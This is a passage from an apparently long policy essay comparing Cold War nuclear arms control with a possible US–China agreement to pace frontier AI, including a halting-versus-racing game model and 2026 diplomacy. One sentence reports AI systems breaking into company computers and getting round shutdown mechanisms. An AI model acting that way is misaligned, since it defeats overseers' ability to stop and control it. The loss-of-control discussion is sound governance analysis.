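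A third possibility is that no agreement could have satisfied both governments. The Americans were demobilising and feared the Soviet army in Europe, so they would not give up the bomb until inspection was working. The Soviets had no bomb, and inspection would have revealed the locations of their most important factories to a rival that had one. Each side considered the other's minimum demand too dangerous. Gromyko also recalled that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons, which suggests that distrust and ambition reinforced each other.

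Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. That seems right for 1946. The third explanation is the most convincing of the three because it doesn't depend on Baruch's personality or on either side negotiating in bad faith, and it explains why small concessions changed so little.

We can't tell whether Bohr was wrong in 1944, because nobody tried what he proposed, which was for governments to talk before the alliance broke down and before one of them had used the bomb. Telling Stalin about the project would have done less harm than Churchill feared, since Soviet spies had already reported it. For the same reason, Stalin would have learned little except that his allies were willing to be open with him. He might have valued that, or he might have built the bomb anyway.

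### What access could achieve

Scientists' access to officials was most useful when the officials already had a decision to make and wanted help with it. Bohr spoke to Roosevelt and Churchill, but neither had asked for advice on postwar control, and both could dismiss him without proposing an alternative. Oppenheimer taught people who had to write a policy. He had absorbed many of Bohr's ideas at Los Alamos, so Bohr probably influenced American policy more through Oppenheimer than through Roosevelt.

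The scientists' early and correct warnings were not enough. They predicted a Soviet bomb within a few years, but in 1945 officials could choose Groves's estimate instead if they preferred it. By the time the government proposed international control, it had used the bomb, the wartime alliance was falling apart and the Soviet programme was well under way. A briefer who thinks an agreement has to come early therefore needs to ask for a specific step by a specific date, which Bohr's letter to Churchill did not do.

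The American scientists also had no influence over the Soviet government, whose consent they needed most. Skobel'tsyn could write to Moscow and Oppenheimer could advise Washington, but they had no regular way to work out together what both governments might accept. Soviet and American scientists first got a regular way to do this when the Pugwash conferences began in 1957, by which time both countries had hydrogen bombs.

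## Arms control experts and governments, 1955 to 1991

At least three of the 22 people at the first Pugwash conference, in July 1957, had taken part in the arguments over the atomic bomb in 1945 and 1946. Leo Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch had tried to stop the United States from bombing Japan without warning, and Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn had advised the Soviet delegation during the talks on the Baruch Plan. By 1957 they also had to worry about the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the United States had tested one in the Pacific that released almost twice the energy its designers expected. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites an official analysis that found hazardous fallout over about 5,000 square miles. Some of it fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and the radiation contributed to the death of a crew member.

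### New ways to reach officials

The idea for the conference came from a statement that the philosopher Bertrand Russell released in London in July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it a few days before he died. Its eleven signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and asked scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton hosted the first meeting at his house in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia.

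Pugwash participants were supposed to speak for themselves, not their governments, and usually avoided publicity, but governments interfered anyway. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) describes how Beijing controlled the Chinese delegation. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade some of the US government's arms control advisers to pursue separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Some Americans stayed in close contact with the White House, which gave them more credibility with foreign colleagues.

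These ties made the scientists less independent, but they also helped make the meetings useful. Agreement from a Soviet physicist with no connection to his government would not have affected Soviet policy.

Scientists also gained a standing role in the American government. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, Eisenhower made James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, his science adviser. He also upgraded a group of leading scientists into the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its members were expected to advise the president, whereas Bohr had needed a Supreme Court justice to get him a meeting with Roosevelt.

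Meanwhile, economists and political scientists were changing what arms control meant. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that enemies have a common interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, so they can cooperate on weapons while remaining enemies. They thought a measure that made a surprise attack less tempting was worth having even if both arsenals stayed the same size. Their argument made arms control much easier to raise in a defence ministry, because an official could support it without believing in disarmament or trusting the Russians. Halperin later worked on arms control at the Pentagon.

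In September 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, with its own director and staff. The government now had an office responsible for arms control, whereas the Harris brothers could not find a similar office for AI in 2021. The agency still had to argue with the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built nuclear weapons and had far more money.

### Briefing against a test ban

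Opponents of arms control also had access to the president. On 24 June 1957 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, took three scientists from the Livermore weapons laboratory to see Eisenhower. Time's *The Clean Bomb* names them as Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and Mark Mills, and reports that the meeting lasted 45 minutes. It was a counter-briefing, meant to keep an official from accepting somebody else's advice. Eisenhower was interested in ending nuclear tests, largely because fallout was making the United States unpopular. The scientists told him that more testing would let them build "clean" hydrogen bombs that produced very little fallout.

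The scientists persuaded Eisenhower, at least for a while. Two days later he told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, according to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the source notes to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, a history of the weapons scientists. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had also heard the scientists but remained sceptical. He wrote to urge the president not to change his position on a test ban.

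Dulles had good reason to be sceptical. Herbert York, Livermore's own director, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one. The versions the laboratories prepared for tests in 1958 were much too big for the missiles then planned. Even a perfectly clean bomb would release neutrons that made the surrounding earth, air and water radioactive.

Eisenhower also suggested that if clean bombs were so much better for everyone, perhaps the United States should share the technology with "the other fellow", a conclusion his visitors had not intended. Outside the Oval Office, Teller asked an aide to tell the president that this would not be a good idea.

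Four months later Eisenhower heard the opposite case, which, like Teller's, appealed to American military advantage. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records a meeting on 29 October at which the physicist Isidor Rabi presented the findings of a group of scientific advisers, with Strauss present. American scientists believed that the warhead for the new Soviet long-range missile had a defect. The advisers thought the United States should consider stopping tests at once, before the Soviets could discover and correct it.

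A president can't settle a dispute between eminent physicists by himself, which was one reason to have a science committee. In March 1958 Hans Bethe, a member of the committee, led a study for the National Security Council. His group expected the United States to be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon by the end of the year, and thought monitors could detect most Soviet violations of a test ban, except small explosions. When Bethe presented the findings, Dulles asked searching questions and most of the others listened in "stony silence".

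Burr and Montford describe the committee's study as part of an effort by White House scientists to persuade Eisenhower to support a ban, so the committee was not neutral. But its members had to put their reasoning in writing, and other government scientists could challenge it.

### The Geneva experts and the big hole

Eisenhower, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed that before diplomats negotiated a test ban, scientists would work out whether it could be monitored. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton (equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests as small as five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or how an international body would decide whether to send inspectors to a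 suspicious site.

The day after the experts finished their report, Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests for a year if the Soviets did the same. Expert reports rarely have such a quick effect, but Eisenhower had already been looking for a reason to stop. By early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all suspended tests, and their diplomats were negotiating a permanent ban.

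The agreement among the scientists soon came under attack. American underground tests that autumn seemed to show that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. An Air Force office also estimated that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes than anyone had assumed. In Strauss (1958), *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, Teller complains that the American scientists at Geneva had misjudged how easily monitors could detect underground tests. The White House announced the new findings in January 1959. Dulles expected the Soviets to regard this as a breach of faith, and their delegates refused to reopen the technical questions.

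The earthquake estimate was wrong, and the error happened to favour the people who wanted to keep testing. Soviet scientists challenged the numbers, and even some in the Air Force doubted them, but the work was so secret that no review found the mistake for several years. By then the estimate had contributed to American demands for more inspections.

Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, raised a better objection. An underground explosion normally crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. If someone sets off the same bomb in the middle of a very large cavity, the pressure on the walls is lower and the waves are much weaker. In theory this effect, called decoupling, could reduce the signal by a factor of 200, so a 100-kiloton test would look like a half-kiloton one.

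Robert Bacher, who led a review of the problem, doubted that anyone would hide a test in a hole. Hiding a 10-kiloton explosion would take a hole of about a million cubic metres, which would cost $2 million to $4 million. But he could find no flaw in the theory. In July 1959 Eisenhower's new science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that inspectors might have to visit about 1,715 seismic events a year to have a real chance of catching a series of small tests. Kistiakowsky was relying on the mistaken earthquake data. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

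The physics showed only that a country could do what Latter described, and his critics questioned whether any country would go to so much trouble. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, thought an imperfect system would be enough if a violator had to fear getting caught. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted a system with no gaps. They disagreed about how much risk to accept, and more seismology could not resolve that.

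Another weakness of expert contacts was that scientists could understand an argument and still be unable to commit their governments to it. At technical talks in late 1959, Soviet scientists accepted the American claims about decoupling in private but denied them in public, according to Harold Brown, an adviser to the American delegation. In June 1960, Herter regretted that the Soviet government had disavowed what its scientists had said about joint seismic research, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records.

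### Twenty inspections or three

Both governments eventually accepted that inspectors might visit some suspicious sites, but they could not agree on how many visits to allow. Burr and Montford trace the figures for annual inspections on Soviet territory:

| Period | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | Officials privately discussed 100 | "No large number", with no figure |
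| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | As few as 12 | None by late in the year |
| Late 1962 to early 1963 | 8 to 10, though Kennedy would consider 6 or even 5 | 2 or 3 |

The final gap looks small, but the two sides also had not agreed on how the inspections would work. Khrushchev believed the inspectors would be spies, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get qualified observers into a closed country.

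Politics interrupted the talks twice. In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came close to a ban on all but small underground tests, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit that might have approved the deal collapsed. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Khrushchev resumed testing. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

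In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and Kennedy and Khrushchev both became more interested in a test ban agreement. Scientists at a Pugwash meeting the month before had suggested using sealed, automatic seismic stations to reduce the number of inspections. In December Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year, but this was still not enough for the United States.

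The governments finally agreed on a treaty that did not need inspectors. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. American, British and Soviet representatives signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had been deeply sceptical of a ban, but supported this one on condition that underground testing continued and monitoring improved.

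Two supporters of testing had proposed something similar five years earlier. In *A Limited Test Moratorium*, Libby and Teller (1958) suggested that the powers ban fallout outside the test sites, which would remove a powerful objection to testing while letting it continue underground. Teller opposed the 1963 treaty anyway. The Bethe group had wanted a comprehensive ban, so they got only part of what they had asked for. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it also made underground tests routine, and both countries continued to develop new weapons.

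### Why a missile shield could be dangerous

American arms control experts argued that missile defence would make both sides less safe. Unlike the test ban, this was hard to explain to the public, because a system that shoots down incoming missiles seems to threaten nobody. The experts reasoned that if one country could shoot down missiles, its rival would build more to be sure that enough got through. In a crisis, a country with good defences might also be tempted to attack first, hoping to stop the few missiles its rival had left. The experts therefore wanted both countries to remain vulnerable, so that neither could expect to survive a war it started.

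According to *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967* (1967), Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, warned at a January 1967 meeting on missile defence that a race to build anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) would create great uncertainty and destabilise the arms race. The record cites Soviet air defences and the expansion of the American bomber force as an earlier example. It also rejects the need for a shield against China because ordinary deterrence could handle that threat.

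The same argument had to persuade people in Moscow, where many officials saw defence as a government's duty to its citizens. At Pugwash meetings, American scientists tried to convince their Soviet colleagues that limiting ABMs would preserve each side's ability to retaliate. Evangelista and colleagues note that the Soviet participants did not accept this logic at first and that the Americans had to work hard to persuade them. American officials knew of the discussions. *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967) mentions Pugwash as a forum for Soviet officials and scholars, and considers whether Moscow might be particularly receptive to a warning about a new round in the arms race.

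On 23 June 1967 President Lyndon Johnson met Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, in Glassboro, New Jersey. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* reports that Kosygin told Johnson in the morning that offensive weapons caused far more tension than missile defences did. Over lunch Johnson had his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explain the case for limiting nuclear weapons. Kosygin said he would agree only if they considered offensive and defensive weapons together. He also brought up a speech in which McNamara had said that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. McNamara's point was that missile defences would fail because an enemy could always afford enough missiles to get past them. The speech shocked Kosygin, who thought McNamara was treating the survival of nations as a commercial question.

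Kosygin apparently believed that the Americans wanted to limit only defences. McNamara corrected him at lunch, and Johnson that afternoon. Two days later Kosygin repeated the objection, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, and Johnson corrected him again. Kosygin wanted to discuss the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East first, so he may have had little reason to understand.

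The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later gave a different explanation to an American diplomat, who reported it to Washington in a letter from Moscow published by the National Security Archive (1967). Dobrynin thought McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin privately. He said the large audience had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more convincing when he talked to Dobrynin alone, and the lunch had ended before McNamara could finish. Dobrynin added that a diplomat had trouble defending an agreement when its opponents raised technical arguments he couldn't answer. The American took these opponents to be the Soviet military.

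If Dobrynin was right, Soviet supporters of an agreement needed scientists who could answer the generals, and those scientists could learn the arguments at meetings such as Pugwash. His comment also suggests that briefing a head of government has limits, because even if McNamara had convinced Kosygin, somebody in Moscow would still have had to win the argument after the Americans left.

The Soviet Union agreed to talks in 1968, but its invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed them until November 1969. By 1970 the two sides had largely exchanged positions. Soviet negotiators were willing to sign an agreement on missile defences alone, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles too. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two defensive sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each. They also signed an interim agreement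 on offensive missiles.

The Soviet change of position is good evidence that the American experts had persuaded the Soviets, but it is not conclusive, because circumstances had also changed. In August 1969 the US Senate came within one vote of blocking Safeguard, a new missile defence system. The programme survived, so the Soviets now had a strong interest in stopping an American system that might become better than theirs, whether or not they accepted the theory of mutual vulnerability.

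### Seismologists in Kazakhstan

In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and asked the United States to do the same. One of the Reagan administration's objections was that nobody could reliably verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismologists and their instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The first station was running by July.

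Khrushchev had refused to let in more than a few inspectors, but under Gorbachev a private organisation had scientists beside a Soviet test site within months. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who arranged much of this on the Soviet side, was also an adviser to Gorbachev, so he could speak to him directly.

The project did not lead directly to a test ban. The United States had never stopped testing, and when the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987, the scientists had to switch off their instruments during the explosions. But it was now harder to argue that Moscow would never let foreigners near its most secret sites, and in December 1987 the two governments signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles with extensive on-site inspections. The seismologists can't take all the credit for that, since Moscow had already accepted inspections of military exercises in September 1986, and Gorbachev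 had his own reasons for opening up the country.

### What experts added

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, offers an influential theory of how experts shape policy. Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and a claim to policy-relevant knowledge, who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a common policy project. When officials face a problem they don't understand, they need somebody to explain its causes and what their choices might lead to. Experts who provide the explanation can affect what officials see as their country's interests. If these experts get jobs in government and international bodies, their ideas may outlast the crisis that made officials listen.

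Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that an American community of scientists and strategists played a key role in creating an understanding of nuclear arms control that governments on both sides of the Cold War came to share. No nuclear war had ever taken place, so leaders could not learn from experience how one might start or how to control it. They relied on theories and abstract models, many of which came from this community.

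Missile defence fits this account well. Officials would not easily conclude from ordinary military experience that a defensive weapon could make war more likely, so someone had to develop the argument and teach it to people in both countries.

The test ban fits Haas's account less well, because the experts disagreed. Bethe and Teller were both outstanding physicists with access to senior officials in Washington. They shared standards of evidence for much of the physics but had different policy goals. Officials who were uncertain could choose the expert whose advice they preferred. Nuclear testing was always a subject of political conflict, and Haas accepts that power, at home and abroad, limits what experts can achieve. He cites work by G. John Ikenberry, who found that agreement among economists after the Second World War had its effect in areas away from such conflict.

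A good deal of evidence supports a more sceptical view, that governments signed these treaties because it was in their interests and would have done so without much help from scientists. Kennedy wanted a test ban largely to stop other countries, above all China, from getting the bomb. His administration considered military action against the Chinese programme and told its negotiator to find out whether Khrushchev might cooperate. Khrushchev was unresponsive, but he was quarrelling with Beijing, and the American negotiator thought he wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. Money mattered in the missile defence talks. Johnson told Kosygin that an agreement would at least prevent an increase in both military budgets.

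The Cuban missile crisis is probably the best example for the sceptics. Eight years of petitions, conferences and technical reports had not produced a treaty, and then one followed less than ten months after the two countries came close to war. The crisis clearly made both leaders more willing to agree, but it did not settle the dispute over inspections, and they still could not agree on a comprehensive ban. The United States had already proposed a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, so after the crisis the leaders could return to a proposal that officials and scientists had worked on for years.

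The cost argument against missile shields is hard to separate from expert influence. A finance official can add up the price of a shield, but needs an engineer to know how cheaply an enemy could defeat it. When Johnson and McNamara argued that a shield would waste money, they were partly using the experts' argument.

The end of the Cold War raises the same question on a larger scale. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista examines how international networks of scientists and doctors influenced Soviet policy from Khrushchev to Boris Yeltsin, and argues that their work for arms control and disarmament was important. The rival view is that Reagan's hard line and military spending forced Moscow to give in. Abrams (2001), in a review of *Unarmed Forces*, calls that view part of a conservative mythology. Evangelista used Soviet archives, which let him see how scientists argued their case to their own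 government. The archives are much better evidence than a campaigner's memoir, but they can't show what Gorbachev would have done without the scientists. Scientists who wanted continued funding also had reason to tell the government how useful their foreign contacts were.

Experts probably had more influence over what governments agreed to than over whether or when they agreed. They were most persuasive when they had few prominent opponents and a leader was already looking for a way to cut costs or reduce a danger. Even then, governments often adopted the part of the advice that required them to give up the least.

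### How far the comparison with AI holds

By 1963 people had seen what a nuclear weapon could do to a city, and scientists could measure fallout in the food supply. Officials today have seen AI systems break into a company's computers and get round shutdown mechanisms, but they have not seen one kill large numbers of people. Adler's work makes this difference look smaller, because leaders who planned to avoid a nuclear war were also preparing for something that had never happened. However, theories about nuclear war started from weapons that existed, while theories about superintelligence start from much weaker systems, and people disagree about whether we can learn much about superintelligence from how those systems behave.

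Ownership is a larger difference. The American law of 1946 required the Atomic Energy Commission to own all nuclear facilities and the material that fuels reactors, as Hewlett and Holl explain in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. Companies such as General Electric and du Pont ran plants and laboratories for the commission but could not build a bomb and sell it. A president who wanted to stop nuclear tests could order his own government to stop. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a president who signed an agreement would also need the legal power to make them comply. The export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026 was temporary and applied to only one company.

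Only three governments had to agree on the test ban, and China and France stayed outside it. China held another 22 atmospheric tests after its first, and France held 50 in the South Pacific. The treaty was still worthwhile because the countries that had done most of the testing stopped polluting the air. Whether an AI agreement could work despite such holdouts depends on the kind of danger. If the risk of misuse or accidents grows with the number of developers, an agreement that covers most of them would help. If a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, as MIRI believes, one determined holdout could make the agreement useless.

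Arms control was also slow. The three powers needed almost five years from the start of formal talks to reach even a limited test ban, and the ABM Treaty took nearly five years after Glassboro. That pace might be fast enough if superintelligence arrives around 2038, the median forecast in IST's survey, but not if it arrives in two years. Technical advice on AI could also go out of date more quickly. New data, some of it wrong, cast doubt on the Geneva experts' findings within months. A limit on training compute could become outdated for a sounder reason, as algorithms improve.

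Very few civilians lost anything when the atmospheric tests stopped. Teller and Strauss had talked about peaceful uses for nuclear explosions, such as blasting a gap in the mountains around Los Angeles to let out the smog, but no business depended on them. Many businesses already use AI, and its developers hope to sell much more capable versions. Officials who consider a halt should therefore expect briefings against it from people with stronger commercial motives than Teller had. Some of them will be right about the benefits, which makes their advice harder to dismiss than the promise of a clean hydrogen bomb.

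The 1963 test ban treaty covered the nuclear tests that countries could detect from a distance and left out underground tests, which might have required inspectors. Outsiders can see a large data centre and estimate how much electricity it uses, but they can't see what a model inside has learned to do, so AI development is more like an underground test than one in the atmosphere. If governments repeat this approach, their first agreement on AI will cover whatever they can most easily observe, which may not be the most dangerous part.

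## How briefed agencies could help bring about an agreement

At least two governments have to want an AI agreement before they can decide what it should cover. Getting from a warning to a working agreement takes roughly six steps. Officials at home need a shared assessment of the danger, and their government needs a position based on it. The government also needs a channel to its rival, a bargain both would accept, a way to verify that the rival is complying, and a response to cheating. Security and foreign-affairs agencies do much of the work at every step, so they can delay the process at any of them.

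### When halting pays

A simple game helps explain what a briefing has to achieve. Two governments each choose whether to halt their most advanced AI development or to race. The payoffs are illustrative. If both halt, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets −10. If both race, each gets 0.

Without any danger of catastrophe, a race between two governments is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did.

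Suppose that if either government races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each receives −100 instead of its usual payoff. Against a government that halts, racing then yields 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p and halting yields 3, so halting is better once p exceeds 7/110, or about 6.4%. Against a government that races, racing yields −100p and halting yields −10(1 − p) − 100p. Racing is better by 10(1 − p), however large the danger, because a government that halts alone falls behind and still faces the catastrophe its rival might cause.

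Once both governments estimate the danger at above 6.4%, they are in an assurance game, where each side prefers restraint if and only if it expects restraint from the other. The table gives one government's payoffs.

| Choices | No danger | 10% danger if anyone races | 10% with one racer, 25% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races, rival halts | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| It halts, rival races | −10 | −19 | −19 |
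| Both race | 0 | −10 | −25 |

In the middle column, a government unsure what its rival will do should halt only if it thinks the rival is more than 9/13 (about 69%) likely to halt. A rival that puts the danger at only 2% will race whatever the other government does, since racing alone would give it 7.8 instead of 3. A government that knows this should race too, so successfully briefing one government changes nothing if the other remains unconvinced.

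Good inspections can partly make up for a government's doubts about the danger. Suppose inspectors might catch a cheat early enough for the other side to resume racing and erase the cheat's lead. A government that puts the danger at 2% would then comply if it thought the chance of being caught that early was above about 49%, while one that saw no danger would need a chance above 70%.

In the last column, a second racer adds to the danger because competition makes both sides hurry. A government whose rival is racing gets −25 if it races too and −19 if it halts, so it does better to halt even if the rival doesn't. This is a strong argument for a government to stop first, but it holds only if the second racer adds more than nine percentage points to the risk.

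The case for halting also depends on how bad it would be to fall behind. A government that thinks domination by its rival would be nearly as bad as the catastrophe might score falling behind at −80 instead of −10, and one-sided restraint would then no longer be worthwhile. With a constant danger of 10%, the government would want to be about 95% sure that its rival would halt too. Defence officials, whose job is to worry about falling behind, may well think this way, so they will want strong evidence about the rival as well as about AI.

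### Agreeing at home

Intelligence agencies can help a government form a shared view by writing a single assessment that combines test results from bodies such as CAISI with intelligence on foreign projects. A useful assessment would cover how likely the country's own projects are to lose control of their AI systems, how likely a rival's projects are to do so, and what the rival's leaders believe about both risks.

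An assessment that covered only the power of superintelligence would, like a one-sided briefing, raise the 10 in the game and leave p close to zero. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same danger, arguing that the very best outcomes involve a US government that is wide awake to AI, but that the very worst are close by.

On 28 July 2026, staff at the frontier labs gave Washington a reason to assess the danger when they published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) puts the number of signatures at 1,324. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked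 the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control.

The signatories wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet. According to The Decoder's summary of their argument, they wanted this option because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The comparison in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is slightly misleading. If the signatories would really slow down once their rivals did, the labs' situation is closer to an assurance game, which is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma.

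The letter is good evidence that concern about automated research is common among people who have seen the unreleased systems, but weaker evidence that the labs would accept limits. Signing was easy because the letter obliges no company to do anything and, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Rules that apply to every lab could also protect the companies that are already ahead.

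The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined the letter's three claims: that the labs are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that the option to slow down is a good response. IFP found evidence of rapid progress towards automation but was less sure how much this would speed up AI. Anthropic's own tests showed its recent models on a faster trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no acceleration as of August. IFP considered the other two claims harder to measure but thought the possible harm was serious enough to justify preparing.

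IFP proposes a conditional version of pacing. The government would set thresholds in advance by deciding which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. A lab that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety work or to wider use of existing AI. Departments that disagree about superintelligence could all support this, because those that expect no lab to reach a threshold lose little by agreeing to it. But those same departments could argue for raising the threshold when a lab gets close.

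Diplomats usually draft the negotiating position, and defence and intelligence agencies say which terms they could accept. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted a test ban that still allowed underground testing. But an agency that wants no agreement can insist on terms the rival is bound to refuse.

### The channel to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, but these soon stalled. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) concludes from this that both delegations should pair senior officials with technical experts. The channel reopened in 2026, when Trump and Xi met three times.

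| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What is in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Trump confirmed in an interview that they had talked about AI guardrails | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI | A Chinese foreign ministry statement |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" will meet by November, and the two countries will set up a channel for AI incidents | An "AI Dialogue" will cover risks and benefits and meet next in November, and the two countries will set up a channel for AI incidents | Both governments announced the dialogue and the channel |
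| Shenzhen, November | Some joint guardrails are needed, and humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI | The two countries should keep AI always under human control | No written statement contains the military agreement |

China announced the dialogue first. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the foreign ministry's statement of 19 May, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had not yet formally announced it. By late September, officials had held a first session. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) points out that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

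The September agreement is the firmest of the three. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the incident channel in one item, and adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The American version, reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), has the same November deadline for the next meeting. The White House said the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese list still uses "AI".

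Terminology could matter later, because a limit on superintelligence would have to define it. Trump said that he and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen on 19 November without going into exactly what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The main evidence for the military agreement is the account of Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement on CNBC the day after the talks. Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement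 released after the talks included the agreement. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's own account was that AI should stay "always under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation after two seconds is at least formally involved in the decision. The agreement also does not limit what labs can build.

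The incident channel may be more useful against loss of control. In a crisis like the one in RAND's exercise, a working channel would let Beijing quickly deny responsibility and offer evidence. Agencies on both sides would first have to settle who answers, what counts as an incident, and what technical data they can share without revealing secrets. They could also rehearse using the channel.

### What Chinese leaders believe

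Because restraint in the game depends on the rival's beliefs, Washington needs to know how seriously Chinese leaders take the danger. Their public statements leave this unclear. According to China's account of the September talks, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan 2026), Xi offered to work with the United States to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. That language fits a worry about terrorists at least as well as one about uncontrollable machines. The offer also presents China as the responsible power, which Beijing would want whatever its leaders privately thought.

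Chinese experts offer somewhat better evidence. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, one contributor writes that Chinese and American specialists have quietly continued unofficial dialogues for several years, and that these cover loss of control. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder considered the results similar to his company's. This suggests that Chinese specialists take the danger seriously, but specialists do not decide policy in either country.

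Other Chinese commentators and state media were more suspicious before the September summit, according to Asia Times. They said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American controls and thought these would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), however, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

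An intelligence agency can look for evidence that is harder to fake than a speech, such as whether Chinese regulators have ever made a lab delay a model, or how much the government spends on safety research. IFP wants American agencies to collect information from Chinese regulators, lab executives and research leads, mainly for warning of dangerous projects and broken promises. But the same sources could reveal that Chinese officials are frightened too, which analysts who look only for threats might miss.

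### What each side would have to give up

MIRI's draft treaty is one example of how large the eventual agreement might be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while leaving today's AI in use.

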